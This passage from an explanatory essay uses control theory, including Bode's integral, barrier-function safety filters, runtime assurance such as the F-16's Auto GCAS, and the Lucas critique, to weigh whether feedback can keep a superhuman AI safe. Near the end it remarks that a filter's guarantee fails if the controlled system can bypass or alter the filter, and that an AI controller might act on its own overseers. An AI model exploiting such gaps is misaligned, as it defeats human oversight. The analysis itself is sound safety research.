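### Bode's integral

The **sensitivity**, S = 1/(1 + L), where L is again the loop gain at the disturbance's frequency, is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback. Feedback shrinks errors at frequencies where the size of S is below 1 and enlarges them where it is above 1, because a late correction can push in the same direction as the error.

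The loop described earlier moves its output toward the set point at a rate of c times the error, with a delay of 0.1 seconds. With c = 5, it shrinks a disturbance that oscillates at 1 radian per second to a fifth of its size, but enlarges one at 11.5 radians per second by 59 per cent. Doubling c shrinks the slow disturbance to a tenth of its size, but raises the worst enlargement at any frequency from 1.6 times to 3.1 times.

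Hendrik Bode found an exact law behind this exchange. If the plant and the controller are both stable, then

∫ ln|S| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upward. Because of the logarithm, halving the errors across one range of frequencies costs as much as doubling them across another range of the same width. If the plant has unstable modes, whose deviations grow like e^(pt), the total is larger:

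∫ ln|S| dω = π × (p₁ + p₂ + …),

with one growth rate p for each unstable mode. The increases must then outweigh the reductions. The law holds for every linear controller that stabilises the loop, provided that the plant and the controller respond less and less to very fast signals, as physical devices do.

Stein (1989) centred *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, on this law. In the published version, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

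Nearly all the dirt has to fit below a frequency that Stein calls the available bandwidth, Ω. Beyond Ω, parts bend, computers sample too slowly and the model stops being reliable. Ω is roughly where the relative model error W, from the discussion of robust control, stops being well below 1. Frequencies have no upper limit, so in theory a designer could spread the dirt over an enormous range, in a layer too thin to matter. But Stein points out that the loop would then have to respond very precisely across that whole range, and no real machine does. A poor model of fast behaviour therefore lowers Ω and leaves less room for the dirt.

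If the designer spreads it evenly, a plant with one unstable mode has a sensitivity of

s = e^(πp/Ω)

at every frequency up to Ω. Any attempt to do better at some of those frequencies makes others worse.

### Short sticks and unstable aircraft

Most people can balance a broomstick on one hand but not a pencil. For a stick of length ℓ with its weight at the top, the growth rate p is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so short sticks fall faster. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about two cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The formula gives a sensitivity s of 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 12 for a ten-centimetre stick. Since 1/s is the distance of Nyquist's curve from the critical point, the curve for the short stick passes only about 0.08 from that point, and slight imperfections in the person's movements are enough to make the loop unstable.

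The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed the same problem. An aircraft is unstable if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because when the nose rises, the lift increases and pushes it up further. Designers accept this because an unstable aircraft can be lighter, more efficient and more agile. At some subsonic speeds, the X-29's deviations grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds, so flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick.

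The X-29's fuselage began to flex at about 40 radians per second, which limited the available bandwidth. Stein uses this figure, the growth rate of the aircraft's instability and the range of frequencies in which it had to perform well to calculate that the sensitivity had to reach about 1.75 at some frequency. That corresponds to a phase margin of roughly 35 degrees, while the military standard required 45. Several teams looked for a controller that met the standard, using methods that did not reveal this limit, and none succeeded. The X-29 flew under an exemption and completed 374 test flights without an accident. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

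An unstable plant also needs a controller that never stops working. If the controller of an unstable aircraft fails, Stein writes, "you eject or you die". The X-29 therefore carried three digital control channels that could outvote a faulty one. Because a design mistake would affect all three identical channels, the aircraft also carried three analogue backups with simpler control laws.

### When the corrections run out

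Bode's law takes for granted that the controller can push as hard as it likes. Real controllers have limited control authority. Suppose that a plant obeys

dy/dt = py + u,

and the input u can't exceed M in size. Once y is larger than M/p, even the strongest correction is too weak to stop it growing. So feedback can stabilise an unstable plant only within some distance of the set point, and that distance halves if the growth rate doubles.

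A limit on how fast the input can change also delays large corrections, though it doesn't affect small ones. Suppose an aircraft's control surface can turn at most 50 degrees per second, so that it needs 0.4 seconds to turn 20 degrees. If the pilot reverses the stick sooner than that, the surface is still completing the old movement when it should be starting the new one.

Two early Gripens, Swedish fighters that are unstable below the speed of sound, crashed in this way. The first prototype crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein gave his lecture before the investigation was finished and relied on press reports that attributed the crash to the control laws and to limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. He later added that investigators had confirmed this and that a second crash, in August 1993, had similar causes.

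Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident investigators' report on the second crash, largely supports his account. The pilot, who had also survived the first crash, was displaying the aircraft over central Stockholm. As he rolled out of a slow turn, he briefly pushed the stick all the way to the right. The aircraft rolled too far, and when he corrected, the control surfaces began to move at their maximum speed. The aircraft's response fell further and further behind the stick, and his corrections fed an oscillation.

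He then pulled the stick back hard to level the aircraft. Because of the delays, the automatic stabiliser was pushing the same way too, so the nose shot up. Stabilising the aircraft soon required the control surfaces to turn further than they could. About two and a half seconds after the roll-out began, nobody could have controlled the aircraft. The pilot ejected and was unhurt.

The Gripen had a warning light for this condition, but engineers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, without working out how the delay would affect each one. This warning came on when the pilot no longer had enough control authority to recover. Until then he had had little sign that he was close to losing control. Statens haverikommission also faults him for exceeding the limit on the wing's angle to the airflow, and concludes that the ultimate cause of both crashes was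 a failure to analyse bad handling correctly during validation.

The two crashes may have had less in common than Stein suggests. FV-Nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994) reports that a parliamentary commission found that separate defects in the control system had contributed to them. Saab eventually addressed the control surfaces' speed limit with new software. FlightGlobal reported that the software contained 11 filters, which restrict the pilot's commands as the surfaces approach their top speed.

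Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986. At low power, steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. By his estimate, the power grew at a rate of between 1.5 and 2 per second, no faster than a ten-foot stick falls over. Hands can easily keep up with that, but the reactor's control rods could not. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods and switched off several automatic shutdown circuits. When the power rose, the controller drove in the rods available to it at full speed, which was too little and too slow. (Stein stresses that this account of the accident in terms of control is his own simplification.)

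### What a delay costs

With a stable plant, an engineer can cope with a long delay by correcting more gently. The loop with the 0.1-second delay was safe for any c up to 10, and with a 10-second delay it would be safe for any c up to 0.1. This doesn't work with an unstable plant, because the deviation grows faster than a correction that is too gentle can reduce it.

Suppose deviations double every D seconds if uncorrected, and the loop has a delay of τ seconds. Then, with any controller, the closed-loop response, T = L/(1 + L), must reach a certain size at some frequency.

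The derivation starts from a signal that doubles every D seconds, 2^(t/D). An unstable plant can produce this signal without any input, just as an integrator can hold a constant. The loop gain L is therefore infinite for this signal, and L/(1 + L) is exactly 1. Stein states the same condition as a requirement that the sensitivity be zero for the signal.

We can split T into the delay and everything else. A copy of the signal that arrives τ seconds late is smaller than the original by a factor of 2^(τ/D), because the original has kept growing. For the two parts to multiply to 1, the remaining part must amplify the growing signal by the same factor.

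But a stable system can't enlarge a growing signal by more than its largest response to a steady tone. To see why, feed in the growing signal from the distant past until now, then stop. Its total energy is finite, because it was tiny for most of that time. What has come out so far depends only on what has gone in, so it is 2^(τ/D) times as large as the input. For a stable linear system, the peak response to steady tones is also the most by which it can enlarge any signal of finite energy, so that peak must be at least 2^(τ/D). A delay changes the timing of a steady tone and leaves its size alone, so T has the same peak:

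peak of |T| ≥ 2^(τ/D).

The small-gain test requires |W| × |T| to stay below 1 at every frequency. If the limit on the model's relative error is the same at every frequency, that limit must be below 2^(−τ/D).

| Delay, in doubling times | Largest relative model error the test could allow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The model of the plant can be less accurate at frequencies where the loop responds weakly, but it must be at least this accurate at some frequency. A second unstable mode can only make the requirement stricter.

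A small delay can rule out a guarantee that a controller will tolerate large uncertainty. In Doyle and colleagues' example, the strength of an input is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The test could certify a controller when there was no delay, but with a delay of just over a hundredth of a second, no linear controller could pass it.

An engineer with an exact model can control an unstable plant despite a delay, by using an old measurement to calculate the plant's current state and correcting that. New disturbances would still grow by a factor of 2^(τ/D) before the first correction reached them, where τ is the delay and D is the time a disturbance takes to double, but the loop would be stable. If the model is wrong, the calculated state is wrong too, and the error grows throughout the delay. The accuracy the engineer needs therefore rises exponentially with the delay.

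### How many bits a controller needs

Measurements can also be too coarse. Suppose a plant's deviation is known to triple at every step and to start within an interval of width 1. If the sensor sends one bit per step, the first bit shows which half of the interval contains the deviation. The plant then triples that half, so the interval widens to 1.5. The controller's input can shift the interval but can't narrow it, so the width reaches 2.25 after another step and keeps growing.

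With two bits per step, the sensor can narrow the interval to a quarter of its width, which then triples to 0.75 of the original. If new disturbances add n to the width at each step, the width settles at 4n.

In general, a sensor that sends R bits divides the uncertainty by 2^R, while the plant multiplies it by its growth factor. If several modes are unstable, the volume of the region that could contain the state grows by the product of their factors. To keep the deviations bounded, the channel from the sensor to the controller must therefore carry

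R > log₂a₁ + log₂a₂ + …

bits per step, where the a's are the growth factors of the unstable modes. Engineers call this the **data-rate theorem**. Modes that fade on their own don't count. For growth factors of 3, 2 and 1.5, the requirement is 3.17 bits per step, which a sensor can meet by sending three bits at some steps and four at others.

In continuous time, each unstable mode needs more than one bit per doubling time. The X-29's unstable mode needed only about 9 bits per second. (Apart from the units, the total minimum rate is the sum of growth rates in Bode's integral.) However, the theorem assumes that the controller knows the plant exactly, that every bit arrives intact and on time, and that every bit is about the unstable modes. A sensor could send far more data and still leave out the few bits the controller needs.

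Learning controllers face such limits too. The usual proof of Bode's law assumes a linear controller whose settings never change, but *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (Fang and Zhu, 2019) proves a bound without that assumption. The bound covers any controller that acts only on what has already happened, including a neural network. The controller's response is already set when a new disturbance arrives, so it can cancel only the part that was predictable from earlier disturbances. The rest adds directly to the error.

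A better controller can reduce error only as far as the disturbance is predictable. For example, if each disturbance is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, regardless of earlier ones, the bound shows that no controller can guarantee an error smaller than 1. Fang (2014), in *Three Laws of Multivariable Feedback Systems, Extended Spectral Flatness (Extended Wiener Entropy)*, proves a related law for plants with many inputs and outputs: feedback can never make the output more predictable than the disturbance.

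### Measuring an unknown plant often enough

The data-rate theorem assumes a known plant, and the theorem of Xie and Guo in the previous section assumed a plant that moves in steps. Guo's survey also covers an unknown plant that moves continuously while the controller looks at it only every h seconds. It obeys

dx/dt = f(x) + u,

and the controller has to hold u constant from one measurement to the next. The function f is unknown, except that its size is at most L|x| + c. (Here L is a limit on the plant's growth rate, not the loop gain.)

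Guo reports that no feedback law can stabilise every such plant if Lh is greater than 7.53. Whatever the controller does, some permitted f makes the state grow by a factor of at least Lh/2 (four, when Lh = 8) from one measurement to the next. If Lh is less than log 4, some feedback law stabilises them all. Guo left open what happens between the two values.

Doubling times make these numbers easier to compare with the earlier ones. A large deviation that grows at the rate L doubles every 0.69/L seconds. If Guo's logarithm is the natural one, as is usual in mathematics, log 4 is about 1.39, and a controller can control the system if it measures at least once every two doubling times. If measurements are more than about eleven doubling times apart, no controller can handle the worst case. An engineer who knew f exactly, and faced no disturbances, could wait any length of time between measurements,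 because she could calculate how the system would change.

So the faster a plant's state grows, the sooner an engineer must measure it or the more they must know about it. Someone who relies on feedback because they know little must measure quickly, so Millidge's case depends heavily on his suggestion of pausing a self-improving AI after every round. Without such pauses, if faults in the AI's values grew exponentially, each extra doubling time of delay would halve the error that overseers could tolerate in their model of the AI.

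## Can a system be kept out of unsafe states when its dynamics are only bounded?

Overseers of an AI might settle for keeping it away from disasters instead of holding its values at a set point, much as a pilot can fly at many heights without hitting the ground. Engineers have methods for keeping a system out of unsafe states. These methods need limits on how the system can behave but no exact model of it, and some can be added to a controller that nobody understands.

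### Staying inside a safe set

The **safe set** contains the states the engineer allows the system to be in. For a car driving toward a wall, these are the states in which the car hasn't reached the wall. But a car can be in the safe set and still be unable to avoid hitting the wall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour.

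Engineers therefore look for the **viability kernel**, the states from which some controller can keep the system in the safe set forever. (Hobbs and colleagues call the allowed states the constraint set, and reserve "safe set" for a region that a controller can keep the system inside.) The kernel depends on control authority. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, or 40 metres from 20 metres per second. At that speed, the car is in the kernel when it is 50 metres from the wall, but not when it is 30 metres away.

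A controller that keeps a car within a safe set can let the driver steer without intervening until the car nears the edge of the kernel, whereas a thermostat responds to every deviation from its set point. Engineers can therefore add such a controller to a system that a person or another controller is already steering.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the kernel when the engineer can't predict everything that will act on the plant. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) present it as a game in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. The controller tries to keep the system away from the unsafe states, while a second player, representing the disturbances, tries to drive it into them. The engineer must supply limits on what each player can do.

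Suppose that the car's brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, while wind or a slope can speed it up by as much as 1. Against the worst disturbance, the car slows by 5. Let x be its distance from the wall and v its speed toward the wall. If both players make their best moves, the closest the car comes to the wall is

V = x − v²/10.

V is the **value function** of the game. At 50 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, V is 10, so the car stops with 10 metres to spare. At 30 metres and the same speed, V is −10. The car would need another 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 10 metres per second with its brakes fully on. Bansal and colleagues call the states with a negative value the effective unsafe set, because the disturbance can force a crash from any of them.

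Few systems have such a simple formula, so a computer usually works backwards over a grid of states. It starts by giving each state a value equal to its distance from the unsafe states, with a minus sign for states that are already unsafe. Then, for each state, it tries every control input u against the most harmful disturbance w, and looks up the value of the state that would follow a moment later:

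new V(state) = the smaller of the state's own distance and max over u, min over w, of old V(next state).

The first round finds the states one moment away from a crash, the second finds those two moments away, and so on. As the moments get shorter, the rule becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Its solution also provides a controller, since the best input in each state is the one that gives the maximum.

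In this game the controller moves first and the disturbance responds. Bansal and colleagues explain that real wind doesn't react to the driver, but the guarantee has to cover every wind that might blow, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the driver does. The guarantee therefore also holds against an opponent that does react. In another of their examples, the opponent is a second aircraft that might turn the wrong way. The internal model principle gave no such protection, because it assumed that the controller doesn't affect the disturbance. The guarantee still requires the opponent to stay within its assumed limits. If the slope is steeper than the engineer allowed for, the car can hit the wall even from a state with a positive value.

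### The cost of more variables

The car has two variables, distance and speed. With 100 grid points for each, the computer must work out 10,000 values. Three variables need a million, six need a trillion, and ten need 10²⁰. Bansal and colleagues describe this exponential growth as the method's main challenge.

One remedy is to split the system into smaller subsystems. Some systems can be split into parts that share only a few variables, so the computer can solve each part separately and combine the answers exactly. Researchers have done this for six- and ten-variable models of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. When a system doesn't split neatly, they can treat some of its variables as disturbances. The answer remains safe but becomes more cautious, because it guards against combinations that couldn't occur.

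Another remedy is to replace the grid with a neural network that learns an approximate value function. The early results that Bansal and colleagues review covered only two or three variables, though the networks needed less memory than a grid. Researchers have since tried larger problems. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) cites DeepReach, a 2021 deep-learning method for systems with many variables, and *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) cites a survey on reachability in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. However, a network can overestimate how safe a state is. If it gives a doomed state a value of 2 when the true value is −1, the controller will intervene too late. The network's error therefore still needs a bound, and Bansal and colleagues report that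 finding one is possible only in some cases.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers can avoid computing the whole kernel if they can propose a region and show that a controller can defend it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe the region with a function h that is positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. They then require that

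dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ (gamma) is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. So h may fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. It follows that h is always at least its starting value times e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. Earlier methods often required that h never fall at all. Under that rule, a car could never move closer to the wall, even from a kilometre away.

If the controller can always meet the condition, h is a **control barrier function**. A safety filter can then sit between the plant and whatever is proposing the actions. At every moment it solves the problem

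minimise |u − proposed u|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh,

and sends the resulting u to the plant. A proposal that meets the condition passes through unchanged, and any other is replaced by the nearest action that does meet it. For many machines the condition is linear in u, and computers can solve such a problem quickly enough to repeat it at every control step. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) points out that the filter accepts any proposed control signal. Ames and colleagues use a similar calculation for a car's cruise control. The driver's chosen speed is a goal that the controller may give up, and the safe distance from the car in front is a condition that it may not.

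### A vehicle 10 metres from a wall

Suppose that a vehicle is x metres from a wall and that its controller can set its approach speed u directly. A current also carries the vehicle toward the wall at a speed w, and the engineer believes that w is never more than 1 metre per second. Then

dx/dt = −(u + w).

Let h be x, and let γ be 0.5 per second. The filter has to allow for the strongest drift, so the condition becomes −(u + 1) ≥ −0.5x, or

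u ≤ 0.5x − 1.

At 10 metres, the vehicle may approach at up to 4 metres per second. The filter leaves a command of 3 alone and cuts a command of 6 to 4. At 2 metres it allows no approach, and closer than that it makes the vehicle back away to counter the current. If the drift is 1 metre per second and the driver keeps asking for too much speed, the distance halves every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero. If there is no drift, the vehicle stops 2 metres short, so guarding against the current reduces the space the driver can use.

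Now suppose that the drift is really 2 metres per second. At the highest speed that the filter allows,

dx/dt = −(0.5x − 1 + 2) = −0.5(x + 2).

The vehicle now heads for a point 2 metres past the wall and hits the wall after about 3.6 seconds. The filter enforces its condition correctly until the collision, because it calculates with the assumed drift.

The distance past the wall is the excess drift divided by γ. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives the general result that, under certain conditions, a system with unplanned disturbances still stays inside a somewhat larger set. An engineer could therefore draw the edge of the safe set 2 metres in front of the wall. But to choose that gap, she would have to know how far the drift might exceed her limit, which amounts to having a better limit.

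Raising γ also shrinks the overshoot. With γ at 5 it would be only 20 centimetres, but the filter would let the vehicle approach at 49 metres per second from 10 metres away. To keep obeying the filter, the vehicle would then have to brake at about 25 times the acceleration due to gravity. No ordinary brakes can do this, so x is not a valid barrier function for a vehicle with limited brakes. The value function V from the earlier game is a valid barrier function, because V stays constant if the vehicle brakes fully against the worst disturbance, so the condition can always be met. Reachability is therefore one way to find a barrier function, which is often the hardest part of using one.

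A filter that changes each action as little as possible can also leave a system stuck. For example, a robot may have a destination behind a long wall. It always proposes to move straight toward the destination, and the filter removes the part of the movement that would take it into the wall. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite its destination and stops. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns resting points of this kind. A robot stuck at one is still safe, but its owner may be tempted to switch off the filter.

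### Trusted backups

An older way to protect a system is to keep a simple controller in reserve. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the **Simplex architecture**, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the system and a verified baseline controller takes over when the system is about to become unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex and barrier filters as two forms of runtime assurance, the practice of checking and correcting a controller's actions while it operates.

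A backup controller spares the computer from having to find the whole kernel, meaning every state from which some controller could save the system. The computer only has to simulate what would happen if the backup took over now. If the simulated path stays in the safe set and ends somewhere the system can remain, the main controller may carry on. A car can stop by the roadside, a fixed-wing aeroplane can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can settle into an orbit that avoids its neighbours. However, Hobbs and colleagues point out that small errors affect the result more the further ahead the computer has to simulate.

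Runtime assurance is attractive because the proof of safety doesn't depend on the main controller. Commercial aviation limits the most serious failures to one in a billion flight hours, which is more than 100,000 years of continuous flying. Nobody can establish such a figure for a neural network by testing alone. With runtime assurance, engineers verify the monitor and the backup instead. Hobbs and colleagues note that this work gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complicated, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the main controller. They intend runtime assurance to increase confidence in a system, but warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

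AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) relays a report that an automatic backup system took control of a twin-engine Beechcraft and landed it after the pilots lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), the US Air Force Test Pilot School spent April 2026 testing AI agents on the X-62, a research aircraft, along with rules that keep autonomous vehicles within operating limits set by people.

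### An F-16 that pulls itself up

The best evidence from regular use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in late 2014. It guards against crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or busy with something else. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

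Lockheed Martin helped develop Auto GCAS, a system designed to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. According to its page *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a collision using precise navigation, data on the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it.

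Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. During the third call, the system took over and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

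Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, presumably from an earlier date. Much of Lockheed Martin's page dates from about 2019, so the higher count isn't new either, but the head of the company's Israeli division was still citing at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report on plans to fit the system to Israel's F-16s. None of these counts comes with a number of failures, so they don't give a success rate. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths is about its potential. Still, the 2016 recovery is hard to explain without the system, since the pilot was unconscious when it began.

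Intervening early would make it easier to save aircraft, but fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that kept taking over the controls would be dangerous in combat. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command's requirement is that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". Engineers call an unnecessary activation a nuisance, and to avoid causing one they have to know the aircraft well.

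A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, and a pull-up bends its path with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. The path is an arc with a radius of 200²/40, or 1,000 metres, and the aircraft loses about 290 metres of height before it is level. If the engineers can rely on an acceleration of only 30, they must allow 390 metres, and the system will interrupt dives that the pilot could have finished safely. Each second spent rolling the wings level takes another 140 metres. A loose bound on the aircraft's performance would still have saved the student over Arizona, but it would also have caused many unnecessary pull-ups, and pilots might well have turned the system off before he needed it.

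The developers could narrow their bounds through flight tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one series of tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flying. By the time the system first had to save an unconscious pilot, engineers had watched it perform the same manoeuvre many times. The one-try premise doesn't hold for F-16s, because the ground and the aircraft behave the same way whether or not the danger is real.

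### What the engineer has to know instead

So an engineer can put a reliable filter around a controller without knowing how the controller works, whether it is a neural network, a student pilot or someone trying to crash. The filter checks only where each proposed action could lead. This is a substantial success for the feedback reply, but the engineer needs to know about other parts of the system instead.

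A safety filter protects only against the unsafe states that someone has described in advance. Auto GCAS uses a map of the ground, so it doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft. Its developers had to build a second system for those and then combine the two. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes a similar limitation in filters for vehicles. They usually check for collisions and for leaving the road, but a command that passes those checks can still make it impossible to finish the journey. Researchers who put barrier filters on language models have to find a function that is negative for harmful text, which is much harder to define than the location of the ground.

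The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the state. If the sensor overstates the vehicle's distance from the wall by 1 metre, the rule becomes u ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − 1, and with the full drift the vehicle heads for a point 1 metre past the wall. The filter does not reduce the measurement error, just as Black's amplifier did not reduce errors in its feedback path.

The bound on the dynamics must also be true, although a controller can sometimes detect that it isn't. Bansal and colleagues describe a safety framework that takes over when the system nears the edge of the safe region or when new observations reduce confidence in the framework's guarantees. It let a quadrotor learn to fly by trial and error without crashing, even though the safety analysis treated the drone as a single moving point. A vehicle near a wall could similarly compare its commanded speed with its actual speed and detect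 a drift of 2 metres per second long before the collision. This works only if the disturbance reaches full strength early, because a current that stayed weak until the last metre would leave too little time to respond.

Finally, the system needs a fallback that works from the states in which it takes over, and the main controller must be unable to bypass it. An F-16's flight computer can overrule the pilot because the pilot's commands reach the control surfaces through that computer. The proof assumes this arrangement, so it does not cover a controller that could reach the actuators by another route or alter the filter.

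In all of these examples, engineers understand the plant but not the controller. If a superhuman AI is the controller, the plant is whatever the AI can act on, which might include computer networks, companies and its own overseers. The bound would have to cover how all of those respond to actions no person has thought of. Millidge's feedback loop instead treats the AI as the plant, so the bound would have to describe the AI itself.

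## What happens when the controlled system anticipates its controller?

Unlike a house with a thermostat, an economy is made up of people who try to predict what its controller will do next, so they change their behavior when a government starts to steer it, sometimes before the government has done anything. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when many were using control theory to choose policies. In *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*, Kendrick (1976) counted about fifty applications.

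### The Lucas critique

Economists used past data to estimate equations describing how spending, investment and prices responded to policy, and then used the equations to compare new policies. The American economist Robert Lucas objected to the second step in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), arguing that the equations summarise decisions people made while expecting one kind of policy. If people come to expect another kind, they will decide differently and the equations will change. Economists call this the **Lucas critique**.

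One of his examples concerns inflation and output. In a simplified form, with numbers chosen for illustration,

y = 0.5 × (π − πᵉ),

where y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Only unexpected inflation raises output. A seller whose price goes up can't tell at once whether customers want more of his goods or all prices are rising. He assumes a bit of both, and produces more.

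Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent for decades, with unpredictable ups and downs, so that people always expect 2 per cent. The data lie along the line y = 0.5π − 1. An adviser who finds this line concludes that permanent inflation of 6 per cent would keep output 2 per cent above normal. If the government tries this without warning, the forecast is right at first. But once people expect 6 per cent, output returns to normal and the line becomes y = 0.5π − 3. The adviser measured the original line accurately, but its constant term depended on expected inflation, which the new policy changed.

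If a government makes inflation erratic to keep people guessing, each surprise has less effect. In Lucas's model, sellers attribute a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of an unexpected price rise to their own market, where τ is the typical size of price movements in a single market and σ is the typical size of unexpected movements in the general price level. If σ and τ are equal, the fraction is 0.5, which gives the slope used above. If policy then triples σ, the fraction and the slope both fall to 0.1.

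Lucas also showed why a common test for a lasting trade-off was misleading. Economists added past inflation to the equation and summed the coefficients. Suppose 80 per cent of each year's inflation carries over to the next, and people know this. If the coefficient on this year's inflation is 0.5, the coefficient on last year's will be −0.4. Their sum is 0.1, which would mean that each extra point of permanent inflation raises output by 0.1 per cent, even though it has no lasting effect.

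Ignoring expectations can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment as if firms believed it would be permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to invest immediately. Lucas calculated that if credits typically last one year and follow about five years without one, a credit could have about 4.5 times the effect on investment that the standard method predicts.

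Lucas argued that economists' success at forecasting the next few quarters was no evidence that they could predict how the economy would respond to a different policy. They forecast well by continually adjusting their equations to recent errors, much as an adaptive controller does.

### Planning against people who plan

Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why control methods built for passive plants go wrong when the system anticipates its controller. Optimal control assumes that current outcomes depend only on the plant's present state and on decisions already made. In an economy, current outcomes also depend on what people expect the government to decide later.

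One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government could convince people that it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But people know that once enough houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there, and the government then builds the dams.

The same thing happens with inflation. Suppose a central bank would like output to be 4 per cent above normal and inflation to be zero, and it minimises

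π² + (y − 4)²,

with y given by the earlier equation. If people expect no inflation, the bank's best choice is 1.6 per cent. People can work this out, so they expect 1.6, but then its best choice is 1.92. If they expect that, it is 1.984. The sequence settles at 2 per cent, where people's expectations are correct and output is at its normal level. The bank has caused inflation and gained nothing, although each of its choices was the best available given what people expected. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, output would be just as high.

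Kydland and Prescott also simulated what they thought governments were doing. Economists estimate an equation for how firms invest, the government calculates the best tax credit on the assumption that firms will keep investing in the same way, and firms adapt to the new policy. The economists then find that the equation has changed, and they start again. This process usually converged, but always to a policy that was worse than some other simple feedback rule. In one case, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round.

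"Rules Rather than Discretion" concluded that control theory could not work for economic planning if people's expectations were rational. Its simulations support a narrower conclusion, because the rules that did better were also feedback rules. The mistake was to keep recalculating the best policy as if people wouldn't notice.

### Goodhart's footnote

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had a similar experience. He recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that his work around 1970 found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct controls on lending, since interest rates alone could apparently control the money supply. But in 1972 and 1973, a broad measure of money grew far faster than the relationship predicted.

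Goodhart thought the equation broke down largely because banks were now free to compete. They offered such high interest on large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. The equation for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, continued to work. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the equation for the central bank's preferred measure broke down worst.

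**Goodhart's law** began as a joke in a footnote to a 1975 conference paper. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The law is now usually taken to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. According to the same account, the law rests on limited observation, unlike Lucas's argument, but is somewhat more general. For example, officials who have set a target may change their own behaviour so they can claim to have met it.

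The original case is less clear-cut than Goodhart's law suggests. Critics blamed lax monetary policy for the rapid growth of money. Goodhart also concedes that the broad measure of money rose and fell before inflation did, which convinced most British monetarists that it was the right measure to watch.

### What economists did about it

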